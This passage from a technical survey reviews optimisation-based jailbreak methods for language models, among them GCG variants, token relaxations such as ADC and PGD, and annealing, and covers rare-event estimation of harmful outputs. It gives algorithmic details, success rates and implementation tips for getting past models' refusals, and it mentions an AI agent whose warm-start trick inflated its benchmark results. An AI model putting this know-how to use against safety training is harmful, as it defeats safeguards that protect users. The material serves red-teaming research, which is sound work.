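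*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) uses this relaxation in a method called Soft-GCG. The method lowers the temperature either steadily from 2.0 to 0.1 or in three phases from 2.5 to 0.01, then takes the highest-scoring token at each of 20 positions. On Llama-2, Soft-GCG had a higher success rate than GCG and took about 2.5 minutes per run, compared with 81 minutes for GCG.

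The success rates are hard to trust because the judge only checked for refusal phrases. In another experiment in the same paper, GCG suffixes succeeded 76% of the time according to this judge and 0% according to two model-based judges. Requests with no suffix scored 39%. The speed advantage is also little evidence of how the method performs on harder models. On Google's Gemma 3 family, Soft-GCG scored 58% with 1 billion parameters, 34% with 4 billion and 0% with 12 billion. These models have a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, which makes the relaxed problem larger, but Cakar and colleagues could not separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of safety training. They report no run at a constant temperature, so their results do not show whether the cooling helps.

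### Limiting the spread of the weights

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adjusts the weights directly instead of going through scores. A gradient step can leave some weights negative or change their sum, so the method moves them to the nearest valid set of weights. It subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative results to zero, which on its own eliminates many tokens. For example, 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0 after subtracting 0.2.

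A second correction limits how spread out the weights are. It caps their Gini index, an entropy measure equal to 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.42 for weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which a limit of 0.32 would move to 0.8 and 0.2. The paper's pseudocode prints the comparison the wrong way round, so anyone implementing it should check it on an example like this. The limit tightens steadily at first, then loosens and tightens again in cycles. After every step, PGD rounds the blends to a real suffix, computes its loss and keeps the best real suffix found so far, so a low loss on the blends alone does not count as a success.

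In the 2024 test, each method had 60 seconds per prompt to attack Vicuna-7B on 100 prompts. PGD succeeded on 87%, GCG on 83% and GBDA, a Gumbel-softmax method from 2021, on 40%. The four-prompt gap between PGD and GCG could be chance, and Vicuna is so easy to break that the test mainly measures speed. PGD's times also depend on running 25 prompts in parallel.

The ablation provides no good evidence that the entropy schedule helps. Removing it raised the average loss from 0.078 to 0.085, but the standard errors were about 0.01. Working directly with the weights seems to explain most of PGD's advantage over GBDA. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) also works with the weights, but multiplies them by positive factors and rescales them, which keeps them valid without subtracting anything.

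### From dense to sparse

The best evidence for gradual tightening comes from Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*. Their method, ADC, limits the number of tokens that may have any weight at a position. The limit is

S = exp(number of target tokens the model currently gets wrong).

With a ten-token target, S is 22,026 when every token is wrong, which hardly restricts a vocabulary of 32,000. It falls to 148 with five wrong tokens, 7.4 with two and 1 with none. ADC keeps the S largest weights at each position, sets the others to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. With S = 2, weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 become 0.62, 0.38 and 0. If S is 2.7, ADC keeps three tokens at 14 randomly chosen positions out of 20 and two tokens at the other six.

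Unlike a cooling schedule, which tightens whether or not the search is succeeding, ADC tightens its limit only as the model gets more of the target right, and loosens it again if the model makes new mistakes. This adjustment resembles step-size control in ordinary path following.

Hu and colleagues gave ADC 16 random starts of up to 5,000 steps each. At three model passes per step, that is at most 240,000 passes, or 93% of GCG's 257,000. (The paper's figure for GCG is ten times higher, which is inconsistent with its own percentage.) A second version, ADC+, uses eight starts and then runs GCG for 100 steps from the best suffix, which takes 67% of GCG's compute. The table gives success rates on 520 harmful requests, as judged by a language model, and on 574 strings that the target model had to reproduce exactly.

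| Task | Model | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | Llama-2 7B | 53.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| Exact strings | Llama-2 7B | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Exact strings | Vicuna 7B | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Exact strings | Zephyr 7B | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

The relaxation alone did worse than GCG on exact strings for Llama-2, but combining the two did far better than either. Hu and colleagues found that ADC slows down when the loss is already low, which they attribute to its large, fixed learning rate. A short token search can then lower the loss further. A tester who tries a relaxation should therefore reserve some of the budget for GCG instead of relying on the rounded result.

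To test the schedule, Hu and colleagues also ran ADC with a constant limit on the harmful requests:

| Tokens allowed per position | Vicuna 7B | Llama-2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

On Llama-2, the adaptive limit beat the best constant limit by 34 points, but on Vicuna a constant limit of two did almost as well. The experiment did not test a limit that shrinks at a fixed rate, so although tightening the limit helped on Llama-2, the tightening may not need to be adaptive. The optimiser mattered at least as much as the limit. ADC's success rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0% without momentum, which carries each update partly in the direction of earlier ones.

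### How the relaxations fared later

Those results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because both the models and the competing searches have changed. In a broader test, *Claudini* (2026) ran 33 published methods on five open models with the same compute budget. The task was harmless, since the methods only had to make the model produce ten random tokens. *Claudini* also removed features designed for jailbreaks, such as extra weight on the first target token. The table gives each method's average final loss across the five models, both with its standard settings and after automatic tuning on one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B. The tuned results exclude PGD and GBDA.

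| Method | Standard settings | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| PGD | 4.44 | |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| GBDA | 11.01 | |

ADC's large advantage over GCG disappears here, at least on average. ADC had a much lower loss than GCG on Gemma-2-2B (0.27 compared with 1.78) but did worse on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2. Tuning improved GCG on all five models, but it improved ADC only on the model used for tuning and made it worse on the other four. ADC's settings therefore need checking on each new model, and the time spent checking them should count toward its budget.

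ADC was nevertheless the basis for the best new methods in the study. *Claudini* also had AI coding agents design searches, and two agents independently combined ADC with a rescaling of gradients inside the model. The best of these variants reached an average loss of 1.85, but on Llama-2 their losses were above 4, compared with 3.05 for tuned GCG. On a 70-billion-parameter model with a SecAlign defence, the best agent-designed methods made the model print "Hacked" in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned published method.

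The agents' failed attempts also provide some evidence about schedules. One agent replaced ADC's limit with a separate entropy-based limit for each position and ended with a loss of 12.1 on Qwen-2.5-7B. A version with a falling temperature ended at 11.9. An early variant that kept the original limit reached 0.5 after some tuning. The agent tuned neither replacement, so the comparison is unequal, but it suggests that one cannot swap in another schedule and expect the same results.

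*Claudini* also describes a second kind of rounding gap. Its searches used token IDs throughout, including in the final test. If someone types such a suffix in as text, the model's tokenizer may split it into different tokens, and the suffix may stop working. To find a failure input that a user could enter, a tester should convert the suffix to text and back to tokens before running the judge.

Some recent work avoids rounding but does not produce a new text input. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) makes small changes to the embeddings of the original prompt. On four open models, this method succeeded on 72% to 79% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 8% to 38% for a version of GCG and 18% to 49% for a method that appends free vectors. Two judge models had to agree on each success. But rounding the altered embeddings always gave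 back the original prompt, so the results show that small internal changes can defeat the model's refusals, but not whether any text does so. Feeding vectors to a model also requires control of the software that runs it, which ordinary users of a hosted model do not have.

### Starting with an easier request or a shorter target

Finding a suffix for an easy request first and reusing it on harder ones avoids blends entirely. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) call this easy-to-hard initialisation in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, and use it in the I-GCG method. They noticed that GCG's loss fell much faster for some kinds of request than for others, so they found a suffix for one request of an easy kind and started every other search from it.

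Their ablation on 50 requests to Llama-2 tests this starting suffix separately from the method's other changes. Plain GCG succeeded on 54% of requests and took 510 steps on average. With only the new starting suffix added, it succeeded on 68% and took 64 steps. The higher success rate amounts to seven more requests and could be chance, but the eightfold reduction in steps is less likely to be. The average does not seem to include the search for the first suffix. If that search took 500 steps, it would add only about ten steps for each of the other 49 requests. In the Faster-GCG comparison, the full method did worse than plain GCG on newer models, so a borrowed suffix may not help. *Claudini* tests only Jia and colleagues' update rule, not the starting suffix, and uses the name I-GCG for a different method.

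A starting point that seems like an obvious choice may also not help. Akar tried replacing the starting row of x's with a plain instruction to answer in German. The success rate was the same on two models and slightly lower on the other two. There was little room for improvement, since starting from x's already succeeded on 87% to 100% of prompts.

Warm starts can also distort a comparison. In one *Claudini* run, an agent began each search from the suffix the previous search had found, and the training loss fell to 0.03, compared with about 1.2 for its best method without such tricks. *Claudini* classes this as cheating because the budget for each search did not count the earlier searches. The gain also did not carry over to new requests.

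Shortening the target makes it easier to reach. DeGCG alternates between optimising the first target token and the whole target, switching when the loss is low enough or time runs out. In the earlier "hibiscus" example, the first token contributes 6.9 of the total loss of 7.6, so solving it removes most of the loss. With ten random tokens, the loss is spread more evenly and the first token contributes only a small part. This may be why DeGCG did worse than GCG in *Claudini*'s test, where its average loss was 5.33. The test does not measure how well DeGCG works when the first word of a reply largely determines the rest.

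### Adding prompts one at a time

Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix that works on many requests by gradually growing the set of prompts, which is a clearer case of path following. Suppose the tester wants a suffix that makes a model print "hibiscus" after any of ten questions. The search starts with one question and adds the others one at a time.

Any suffix that works on all ten questions also works on the first one, the first two, and so on, so a solution to the final problem also solves every earlier stage. This isn't guaranteed for paths through weakened models, because a suffix that breaks the real model may fail on a weaker copy. The search can still settle on a suffix that works for the first few questions but can't be extended to the others, so it is worth trying the questions in more than one order.

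The steps are unequal. Adding the second question doubles the number of terms in the loss, while adding the tenth increases it by only a ninth. If a new question makes the search stall, the tester can introduce it gradually by minimising

L₁(s) + … + Lₖ(s) + λLₖ₊₁(s),

where Lᵢ is the target loss on question i and λ rises from 0 to 1. This creates intermediate problems without changing the model or using blends of tokens.

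Zou and colleagues' evidence for adding prompts one at a time comes from 2023 models. Yang and colleagues' later tests do not separate the effect of the growing prompt set from the effect of the checkpoints.

### Which methods follow a path

Only the growing set of prompts is continuation in the strict sense, because it carries a solution from each problem to the next. The relaxations fit the term loosely, since they usually change the constraint after a single gradient step, whether or not the current problem has been solved.

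| Method | What changes during the search | Continuation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing set of prompts | Number of prompts the suffix must work on | Yes |
| Soft-GCG | Temperature, which falls on a fixed schedule | Loosely |
| ADC | Number of tokens allowed, which depends on the model's mistakes | Loosely, and the path can reverse |
| PGD | Limit on spread, which tightens and loosens in cycles | Only within each tightening phase |
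| DeGCG | Length of the target, which alternates | Only when it moves from the first token to the whole target |
| Easy-to-hard initialisation | The request, which changes once | No, only a starting suffix |
| Prompt embedding optimisation | Target text, which changes after a failure | No, each attempt starts afresh |

Li, Fung and colleagues chose fresh starts deliberately. Their method changes the target only after an attempt fails, so a warm start would begin from embeddings that had already failed, with a penalty for having moved away from the original prompt. They did not test a warm start, but their reasoning also applies to token searches, where the last string is a better starting point if it solved an easier problem than if it failed.

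## Adding annealing to the search

A token search gets stuck when every swap it tries raises the loss. Continuation gets around this by changing the problem. Simulated annealing works on the original problem but sometimes accepts a string with a higher loss, so the search can leave one local minimum and reach a lower one.

The standard acceptance rule, the Metropolis rule, handles one candidate at a time. The search changes a token and compares the new loss with the current one. It always accepts a decrease, and it accepts an increase of Δ with probability

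exp(−Δ/T),

where T is the temperature. (The temperatures that control response sampling and token blending are separate settings.) At T = 0.1, the search accepts an increase of 0.1 in 37% of cases. At T = 0.02, it does so in 0.7%. A cooling schedule lowers T during the run, so the search wanders at first and is almost greedy by the end. A common choice is geometric cooling, which multiplies T by a constant slightly below 1 at each iteration. *A Metaheuristic Optimization Framework for Discrete Optimization under Strict Time Limits* (2026) offers it alongside several other schedules, including a constant temperature.

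### What slow cooling guarantees

Suppose the temperature is constant and the search is as likely to propose a swap as its reverse. In a long enough run, it then visits each string s in proportion to exp(−L(s)/T), where L is the loss. This is the Gibbs distribution. As T approaches zero, nearly all the visits go to the strings with the lowest loss, but at higher temperatures a crowd of mediocre strings can outweigh one good string. If a single string with a loss of 0.4 competes with a million strings with a loss of 1.0, its share of the visits is

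1 / (1 + 10⁶ · exp(−0.6/T)).

This share is 0.04% at T = 0.1 and 77% at T = 0.04, so the search has to cool a long way before it favours the best string.

In *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988), Hajek worked out how slowly the temperature has to fall. With a temperature of c/log(1 + t) after t candidates, the probability that the search is at a global minimum tends to 1 if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not global. The depth of a local minimum is the smallest rise in loss that the search must accept to get from there to a global minimum. For example, if a local minimum has a loss of 1.0 and every route from it to a global minimum passes through a string with a loss of at least 2.0, its depth is at least 1. Robini and Reissman (2011) call the largest of these depths the critical height.

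Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain where the threshold comes from. The chance of escaping a trap of depth d in one attempt is roughly exp(−d/T), which under this schedule equals (1 + t)^(−d/c). If c = d, the sum of these chances over an infinite run is infinite, so the search keeps escaping however long it has run. If c is half of d, the sum is about 0.64, so the search may never escape.

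The table uses the example above and assumes a critical height of 1.

| Temperature | Best string's share of visits | Candidates needed to cool this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.04% | 22,000 |
| 0.08 | 0.2% | 270,000 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 490 million |
| 0.04 | 77% | 72 billion |
| 0.03 | 99.8% | 300 trillion |

A full GCG run tests 256,000 candidates, so it would end near the second row. Reaching the fourth row would take 280,000 times as many candidates, and if the critical height were 2, it would take 5 × 10²¹. The tester also does not know the critical height. Geometric cooling reaches a low temperature within any budget, but the guarantee no longer applies.

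In practice, a tester saves the best string seen so far, so it does not matter where the search ends. For searches that save the best result, Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis find that over very long runs, the known bound on the chance of missing the optimum is worse for annealing than for a random walk that ignores the loss. They regard such bounds as largely irrelevant. The constants in them are often larger than the number of possible solutions, so the bounds cannot show that annealing beats trying every string.

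Annealing also had mixed results in practice. On the travelling salesman problem, it did better than repeated runs of simple local search but consistently did worse than the Lin–Kernighan algorithm, a specialised method that determines at each step how many connections to change.

### Following a distribution

Like continuation, annealing changes a parameter gradually and starts each stage where the last one ended. But in annealing the parameter changes the distribution over strings, from almost uniform to concentrated on the best ones, while each string's loss stays the same. The string carried forward to the next stage may not have solved anything, whereas in continuation it has solved an easier problem.

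As the loss changes along a path, the best string can switch abruptly, but the Gibbs distribution shifts its weight smoothly from one string to another. Following the distribution therefore has a theoretical advantage, but a single search does not get the full benefit because it holds only one string and can change only one token at a time.

Annealing is also poorly suited to isolated failures. In the example, the search rarely visits the best string until T falls to about 0.05, and by then it rarely accepts large increases in loss. If the neighbouring strings also had low losses, the search could find the right region earlier. Gaussian smoothing has the same weakness with narrow minima. A path through weakened models may avoid this problem, because weakening the model can lower the losses of strings that would otherwise form a barrier. A tester can also use annealing's random acceptance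 within each stage of such a path.

### How T-GCG works

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, add two random choices to GCG and call the result T-GCG. Plain GCG shortlists the tokens with the best gradients and moves to the candidate with the lowest loss. A T-GCG step goes as follows:

1. At each position, T-GCG samples 256 tokens with probabilities proportional to exp(−g/T₁), where g is the token's gradient value. T₁ starts at 0.01 and falls by 4% per step.
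2. It builds 100 candidates, each with one of these tokens at a random position.
3. It computes each candidate's loss and the gap between that loss and the lowest in the batch.
4. It picks the next suffix with probabilities proportional to exp(−gap/T₂), where T₂ is a constant α times the current loss.

T₁ follows a geometric schedule and is about 0.000003 after 200 steps. At that temperature, almost all the probability at a position is likely to fall on one token. Tan and colleagues do not specify whether the same token can be drawn more than once. If it can, late batches will consist mostly of duplicates, so anyone implementing the method should sample without replacement or count the distinct candidates.

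T₂ has no schedule and falls only when the loss does. Suppose the current loss is 2 and the batch contains three candidates, with gaps of 0, 0.01 and 0.05. Their chances of selection are:

| Gap from the best candidate | α = 0.005 | α = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

In a full batch, the poor candidates matter more because there are so many of them. If 98 of the 100 candidates have a gap of 0.05, the best one's chance of being selected is 49% at α = 0.005 but only 10% at α = 0.01. Doubling α can therefore turn a mostly greedy search into a mostly random one.

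T-GCG compares candidates with the best of the batch instead of the current suffix, so it does not use the Metropolis rule, and Hajek's theorem does not apply to it. If all three candidates in the example were 0.3 worse than the current suffix, their chances of selection would be unchanged and the search would still move to one of them. At a temperature of 0.01, the Metropolis rule would accept an increase of 0.3 about once in ten trillion attempts. Plain GCG also moves when every candidate is worse, so T-GCG only makes the choice among candidates more random.

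### Results on a small model

Tan and colleagues tested T-GCG on LLaMA-3.2-1B with harmful requests from AdvBench. They ran each attack with ten random seeds. The table gives average success rates, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Search | No refusal phrase in the response | GPT-4o judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 68.7% (5.1) | 39.9% (3.2) |
| T-GCG, α = 0.005 | 73.6% (4.8) | 37.8% (5.3) |
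| T-GCG, α = 0.01 | 66.9% (3.6) | 31.8% (3.8) |

With the smaller α, T-GCG's success rate rose by 4.9 points when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, but fell by 2.1 points when GPT-4o judged success. If the standard deviations describe the spread across the ten seeds, the gain is about 2.2 standard errors and the loss about 1.1. The clearest effect in the table is a drop of 8.1 points, or about five standard errors, in the GPT-4o-judged success rate with the larger α.

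The runs had 200 steps of 100 candidates, or 8% of the number in a full GCG run, so the test does not rule out a benefit in longer runs. It also does not separate the effects of the two temperatures. Tan and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

The paper also says that annealing can diversify the search, but it reports only success rates. A simple measure of diversity would be the number of tokens shared by successful suffixes from different seeds. Greater diversity would be useful even at the same success rate if it led to different kinds of failure.

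### Other tests of random acceptance

An earlier experiment also found that annealing made little difference to GCG's success rate. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran GCG for 500 steps on each of 100 harmful requests, with and without annealing. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 69% of requests without annealing and 68% with it. On Vicuna, the rates were 99% and 98%. They judged success only by checking the responses for refusal phrases.

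The annealed version was much faster, however. It took 2.7 seconds per step on Llama-2 instead of 9.2, and used a quarter of the computation. An acceptance rule cannot save that much by itself, so the annealed version presumably evaluated fewer candidates per step. The main comparison doesn't include a plain GCG run with equally little computation, so it doesn't show whether annealing helped at all. In the Faster-GCG tests, plain GCG lost only about seven points on Llama-2 when it tested an eighth as many candidates.

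Zhao and colleagues' own method, which uses a small model to screen candidates, succeeded on 81% of the requests to Llama-2. Adding annealing lowered the success rate to 74% but cut the time per step from 2.6 to 1.6 seconds.

*BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) applies a form of the Metropolis rule to harmless prompt searches. Its search uses gradients to propose swaps, so a swap and its reverse are not equally likely to be proposed. The acceptance rule has to correct for this to keep the Gibbs distribution. If a swap lowers the loss by 0.5 at T = 1, but the search is ten times as likely to propose it as its reverse, the corrected rule accepts it only 16% of the time. A tester who wants one failure input has little reason to reject improvements this way, but the correction is necessary for drawing a fair sample from the distribution.

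In one test, the search had to fill a six-token gap before the last line of a four-line Chinese poem. The correct answer was the poem's third line, but the search started with the first. At a constant temperature of 1, it never left the first line. Zhou and Ou then used parallel tempering, which runs several searches at different fixed temperatures and sometimes swaps their strings. Two searches always swap if the hotter one has the better string. If the hotter one's string is worse by 2, searches at temperatures of 1 and 2 swap with probability exp(−1), or 37%. With nine searches at temperatures from 1 to 2, the coldest found the third line.

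This shows that parallel tempering can escape a trap, but it used about nine times as much computation as the single search. Nine independent searches would have been a fairer baseline.

Zhou and Ou also used parallel tempering to improve prompts for 24 ordinary tasks, such as finding the second letter of a word. Average accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.2%, with about two thirds of the gain coming from the second-letter task. On a category-membership task, the loss fell from 324 to 147 but accuracy dropped from 81% to 49%, because the new prompt overfitted the six examples used in the search. Similarly, a red-teaming search may reach a lower target loss without finding more real failures.

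Annealing may help even less when a language model proposes the changes, as in red-teaming tools where one model rewrites prompts to attack another. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, tested this on machine-learning tasks. On one task, writing rules to classify tumours, greedy acceptance reached an average accuracy of 95.9% in 3.3 rounds and annealing reached 94.1% in 6.7 rounds, with only three runs of each. Li suggests that the model's proposals cluster in a narrow region with a single valley, which leaves no barrier for annealing to cross. Attack prompts may have more separate valleys than classification rules, so the result may not apply to red teaming.

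Li's way of setting the starting temperature is useful for token searches too. The tester chooses a typical increase Δ and the probability p of accepting it at the start, then sets T = Δ / ln(1/p). For example, a starting temperature of about 0.031 gives a 20% chance of accepting an increase of 0.05.

Several recent methods escape bad strings without random acceptance. *Claudini*'s coding agents used iterated local search, which runs a search until it stalls, changes a few tokens, refines the result briefly and keeps the new string only if it is better. On a safety classifier from OpenAI, the best method that *Claudini* reports used this technique and succeeded on 32 of 40 harmful requests (80%). The best method from a separate agent run did not use it and succeeded on 30 (75%).

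*Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) replaces one long GCG run with several short ones and continues only selected suffixes. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) selects suffixes from the whole search history, balancing low loss against variety. Its basic local search succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama-2, about the same as GCG's 45%. Selecting from the history and adding a few-shot attack strategy raised the success rate to 80%, but only part of that gain may come from the selection.

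### Independent variables and interacting tokens

Annealing has a strong guarantee for some problems whose variables barely interact. If a greedy search from a random start has a one-half chance of getting each of 20 independent variables right, it gets all 20 right about once in a million starts. Annealing can correct the variables one by one within a single run, because fixing one does not disturb the others.

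Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, prove such a result for gradient descent with random noise. The learning rate, which scales both the gradient step and the noise, plays the role of temperature. Their theorem covers block-separable functions, which are sums of terms that each depend on a small group of variables, possibly after a rotation of the coordinates. The number of steps needed to get close to the global minimum grows only polynomially with the number of variables if the learning rate decreases on a suitable schedule, but can grow exponentially if the rate is small and fixed.

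The proof divides the run into phases with progressively lower learning rates. Each phase has a warm start, because the distribution left by the previous phase is already close to the one required, and this avoids the worst starting points. Starting from scratch at a low rate could trap the search for an exponentially long time. The theorem also requires a smooth function that rises at least quadratically away from its minimum, and a technical condition that the discrete steps converge about as fast as the continuous process they approximate. It guarantees that a run succeeds with probability at least two thirds, so the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is over 99%.

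A suffix does not meet the main condition, because its loss is not separable. If it were, swapping the third token would change the loss by the same amount whatever the seventh token was. But language models interpret tokens in context, so the word "print" might lower the loss for "hibiscus" only if "hibiscus" comes next. Treating all 20 tokens as a single block does not help, because the theorem assumes that blocks stay small as the problem grows. The theorem also concerns real-valued variables, so it could apply at most to blends of tokens, which would still need rounding. If tokens acted independently, annealing would be unnecessary, because a search could find the best token for each position in turn.

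Ozgul and colleagues leave weak interactions as an open question, but they did test one function outside the theorem, which adds a penalty when neighbouring variables differ. With 400 variables, annealing took a median of about 53,000 updates, compared with 8 million without the penalty. The result is encouraging, but this interaction is unusually helpful because all the variables have the same value at the global minimum. Each variable that reaches that value makes its neighbours more likely to reach it too, whereas interactions between tokens can just as easily lead the search away from the minimum.

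A tester can measure how strongly tokens interact before deciding whether to try annealing. Suppose one swap lowers the loss by 0.3 and a swap at another position lowers it by 0.2. If the two positions were independent, making both swaps would lower it by 0.5, so any difference from 0.5 measures their interaction. Each check takes four passes through the model, so testing a few hundred random pairs takes less compute than three GCG steps.

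## Estimating how rare a failure is by intermediate steps

A search can find and confirm a failure input without measuring the failure rate, because it does not count the other inputs that fail. Repeated sampling measures the rate, but it needs millions of responses if failures are as rare as one in a million.

Several methods estimate such rates from far fewer samples by measuring failures where they are common, then working back to the original model or mix of inputs. Importance sampling does this in one step, while multilevel splitting and Logit Path Extrapolation use intermediate steps, as continuation does.

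### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a substitute distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are common, and then corrects for the substitution. Let p(x) be the probability of x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it is not. The failure rate is

μ = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

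The last expression is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x) when x, which can be a prompt or a response, comes from the proposal. The tester therefore draws n samples from the proposal, gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), adds up the weights and divides by n. A failing response with probability 10⁻⁶ under the model and 0.01 under the proposal counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original distribution can.

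A few large weights can still make the estimate unreliable. Suppose a model can print "hibiscus" at the start or end of its reply, and all replies with the word in the same position have the same weight.

| Where the word appears | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.000002 |
| At the end | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

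The true rate is 0.000011. In 1,000 draws from the proposal, about 500 have the word at the start, and these contribute 0.000001 to the estimate. There is a 90% chance that no draw has the word at the end, in which case the estimate is 11 times too low. If one draw does, its weight raises the estimate to about 0.0001, which is nine times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but it is far off in every single run.

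The effective sample size, a common check on the weights for which higher is better, would not help here because it is highest in the runs that underestimate the risk. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. It is 500 in the runs that miss the second kind of failure, because all the weights are equal, and about 1 in the runs that include it.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage and explains why long responses make it worse. The weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. If the original model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

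The ideal proposal would produce only failures and make each one more likely by the same factor. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing all the failures and their total probability, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### Rare tokens in small models

Recent work on language models starts from Wu and Hilton, who drew inputs from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token independent of the others. They counted an input as a failure if the model gave a chosen token the highest logit, which can be checked without error. They generated 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities, and tested their estimators on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator could make only 2¹⁶ model calls, or 65,536, too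 few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

Their two importance samplers differ in how they build the proposal distribution. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses average gradients to make tokens that promote the failure more likely at each position, but draws each token independently. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through the inputs. It uses gradients to propose token swaps, much as GCG does, and accepts them by a Metropolis rule at a constant temperature, so it can favour combinations of tokens. ITGIS did better on the smallest model and MHIS on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to stronger interactions between tokens in larger models.

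They also tested estimators that need no failing input. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. QLD assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

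Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can compute the ratios p(x)/q(x). An ordinary GCG run does not meet this condition, because the probability that the search would end at a given suffix is hard to calculate. A tester could instead build a proposal around a suffix that GCG or a continuation method has found, for example by keeping each token with probability 0.9 and otherwise replacing it with a random one. The weights would then be easy to calculate, but the estimate would usually miss failures far from the known suffix.

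### Whole responses

Single tokens are a poor model of harmful behaviour, since a developer could block them. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole responses to estimate how often the model's random sampling would produce a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. For the proposal distribution, they use a less safe version of the same model, which they make without any training.

The difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of this direction from the activations makes the model more likely to comply. Removing more of it produces harmful answers more often, but also moves the proposal distribution further from the real model's and makes the importance weights less even.

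Two adjustments limit the weights. The proposal can mix in some of the real model's token probabilities, and it can switch to the real model entirely after a set number of tokens. If the mixture gives the real model's probabilities half the weight, no token can multiply a response's weight by more than 2. If the proposal also switches to the real model after ten tokens, all later factors are 1, so no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Angell and colleagues choose the strength of the steering, the mixing share and the switching point together, using a tenth of the requests.

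On five models, estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with rates measured from 10,000 ordinary responses. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. The comparison leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary responses was harmful, so it tests the method mainly at rates of about one in 10,000 and above.

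Some published estimates are far below that. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of sampling could confirm. The most dangerous of 25 paraphrases of the same request had an estimated probability of 0.0015. Paraphrases often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude, although they were not designed as attacks. When Angell and colleagues sampled ordinary responses to the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared sooner. A tester who reports the rate for one wording should therefore also test others.

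Choosing the proposal this way requires some initial harmful examples, which may be hard to get if the failure is very rare. Iterative Unalignment, by Yang, Mittal and colleagues, avoids this requirement by changing the model's weights to create the proposal, as functional homotopy does. It uses gradient descent to increase a smooth stand-in for the failure, with a penalty that keeps the altered model close to the original. The method strengthens or relaxes this penalty during training according to the effective sample size.

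They tested it on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ that depended on particular tokens appearing, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training of the proposal. After training, 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 kept 95% of repeated estimates within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over these events. This error is large, but the estimates can still distinguish a probability of one in ten million from one in ten billion.

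The compute needed for plain sampling grows in proportion to the rarity of the event, so any method that reaches a probability of 10⁻⁸ with moderate compute will have a large advantage over it. The 800-fold gain therefore does not mean that Iterative Unalignment is 40 times better than the method of Angell and colleagues.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides the jump to a rare failure into smaller steps. It needs a score s(x) that is at least 0 for failures and negative for everything else, and that rises as an input gets closer to failing. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied it to neural networks as follows:

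1. Draw N inputs from the chosen distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top 10% reach, and discard the other inputs.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N inputs again.
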